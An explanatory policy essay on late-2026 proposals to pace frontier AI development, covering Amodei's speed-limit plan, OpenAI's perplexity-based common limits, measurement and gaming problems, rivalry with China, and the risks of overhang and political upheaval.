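That September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for companies to slow down. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the worked example overstates the risk of delay. Research that halved the yearly risk would lower the total for the ten-year transition from 12% to 6%, slightly below the three-year figure.

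Under Amodei's three-part plan, companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because nobody can rely on a promise to slow down without a way to check it. Amodei points out that some bank supervisors already work inside the banks they supervise.

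In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, but proposes a law that would include risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Anthropic also adopted a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

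Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei's offer is like slowing down to 85. Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to become extremely capable. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Twelve weeks could be very useful to a team testing a model, but would be of little use to Congress, which took years to create the SEC.

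### Measuring progress so that companies can limit it

An industry-wide speed limit needs a measure that works for every company. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal, which would base the limits partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text it hasn't seen. A model has a perplexity of 2 if it always gives the correct piece a one-in-two chance, and 4 if it always gives it a one-in-four chance. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and both fall as models improve.

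Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which AI companies rarely share, and welcomed the idea of common measures. He wants such measures to help prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which a complete system would have to address.

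One difficulty is that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well, and can make it much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries companies under a pretraining limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also spend the time finding better training methods.

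Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, because they divide text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two models each give the correct word a one-in-four chance. If one treats the word as a single piece, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into two pieces and gives each a one-in-two chance, its perplexity is 2, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more pieces per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's look much closer to any limit.

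In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an independent body could make perplexity scores comparable fairly easily by testing every model on the same data. They worry more about cheating. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as part of a wider set of rules. But it would need competent auditors with access to the companies' training methods and data, and upheaval could make such auditors harder to keep.

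### If rivals don't slow down

Every company that endorsed pacing has a reason to wait for the others to slow down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) notes that a company that slows down alone may lose out to less careful competitors. A law that covers all American companies would solve this within the United States. Amodei says that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

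No American law can slow Chinese companies directly. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills on this subject and wants to maintain export controls. Fist and Khan also want to extend the American lead to buy time for safety. One reader objected that this could mean continuing the research they want to slow, but the United States could instead extend its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips.

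American companies could probably wait six weeks, or even 90 days, without losing their lead. But they couldn't spread the development of dangerous AI over ten years without an agreement with China that both sides could check.

A country can slow the use of AI in its own workplaces with less risk of this kind. Its companies might lose business to foreign competitors that automate faster, but its researchers could keep building and testing models at the same pace.

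### If a pause ends in a sudden jump

Companies can keep learning even when a rule limits what they train or release. Larsen and colleagues use the term "overhang" for the unused progress that accumulates. If a rule limits the size or quality of training runs, companies can keep discovering better methods and save them for later. If it moves chips from research to other work, companies can move them back. If it delays the use of finished models, more capable ones accumulate inside the companies. Someone could also steal the unused methods and pass them to a rival that has accepted no limit.

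Suppose a limit lasts two years, and companies then use two years' worth of stored improvements within three months. Workers and governments would get a quiet period followed by the kind of shock a slowdown is meant to prevent. The quiet period would still have been worthwhile if researchers had used it to prove their safeguards and Congress had used it to create a capable regulator. Larsen and colleagues argue that such an overhang does net harm only if the damage from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained. They propose reducing the overhang by also limiting research on better training methods and by lifting limits gradually.

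Political upheaval makes a limit on AI development less likely to end gradually. A new president might scrap it in the first week, or a company might break it during a government shutdown, while inspectors are furloughed. The improvements that had built up under the limit would then arrive when the government was least able to deal with them.

### If politics gets worse in the meantime

Governments could also get weaker during a delay, for reasons unrelated to AI. In the worked example with a one-off danger, the ten-year transition is safer because it lowers the chance of upheaval to 10%. If a war, a debt crisis or a disputed election raised that chance above 30%, the ten-year transition would be more dangerous than the five-year one. Above 60%, it would also be more dangerous than the three-year one.

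Slowing a change can itself cause conflict. Polanyi recounts that the Duke of Somerset, who governed England for the boy king Edward VI, denounced enclosures, and his opponents accused him, with some truth, of encouraging rebellious peasants. Almost a century later, the Crown campaigned against enclosure partly to strengthen itself against the gentry in a constitutional struggle. Parliament executed two of the king's chief ministers, Strafford and Laud, and the civil war ended the policy for good. A president could similarly use limits on AI as a political weapon by enforcing them mainly against companies that supported the other party.

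A long slowdown could also frighten investors. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. If the market fell far enough to set off a banking crisis, a slowdown meant to prevent upheaval could cause it. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after its announcement in November, which is reassuring. But investors were responding to a 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks, and they might react very differently to several years of slower progress.
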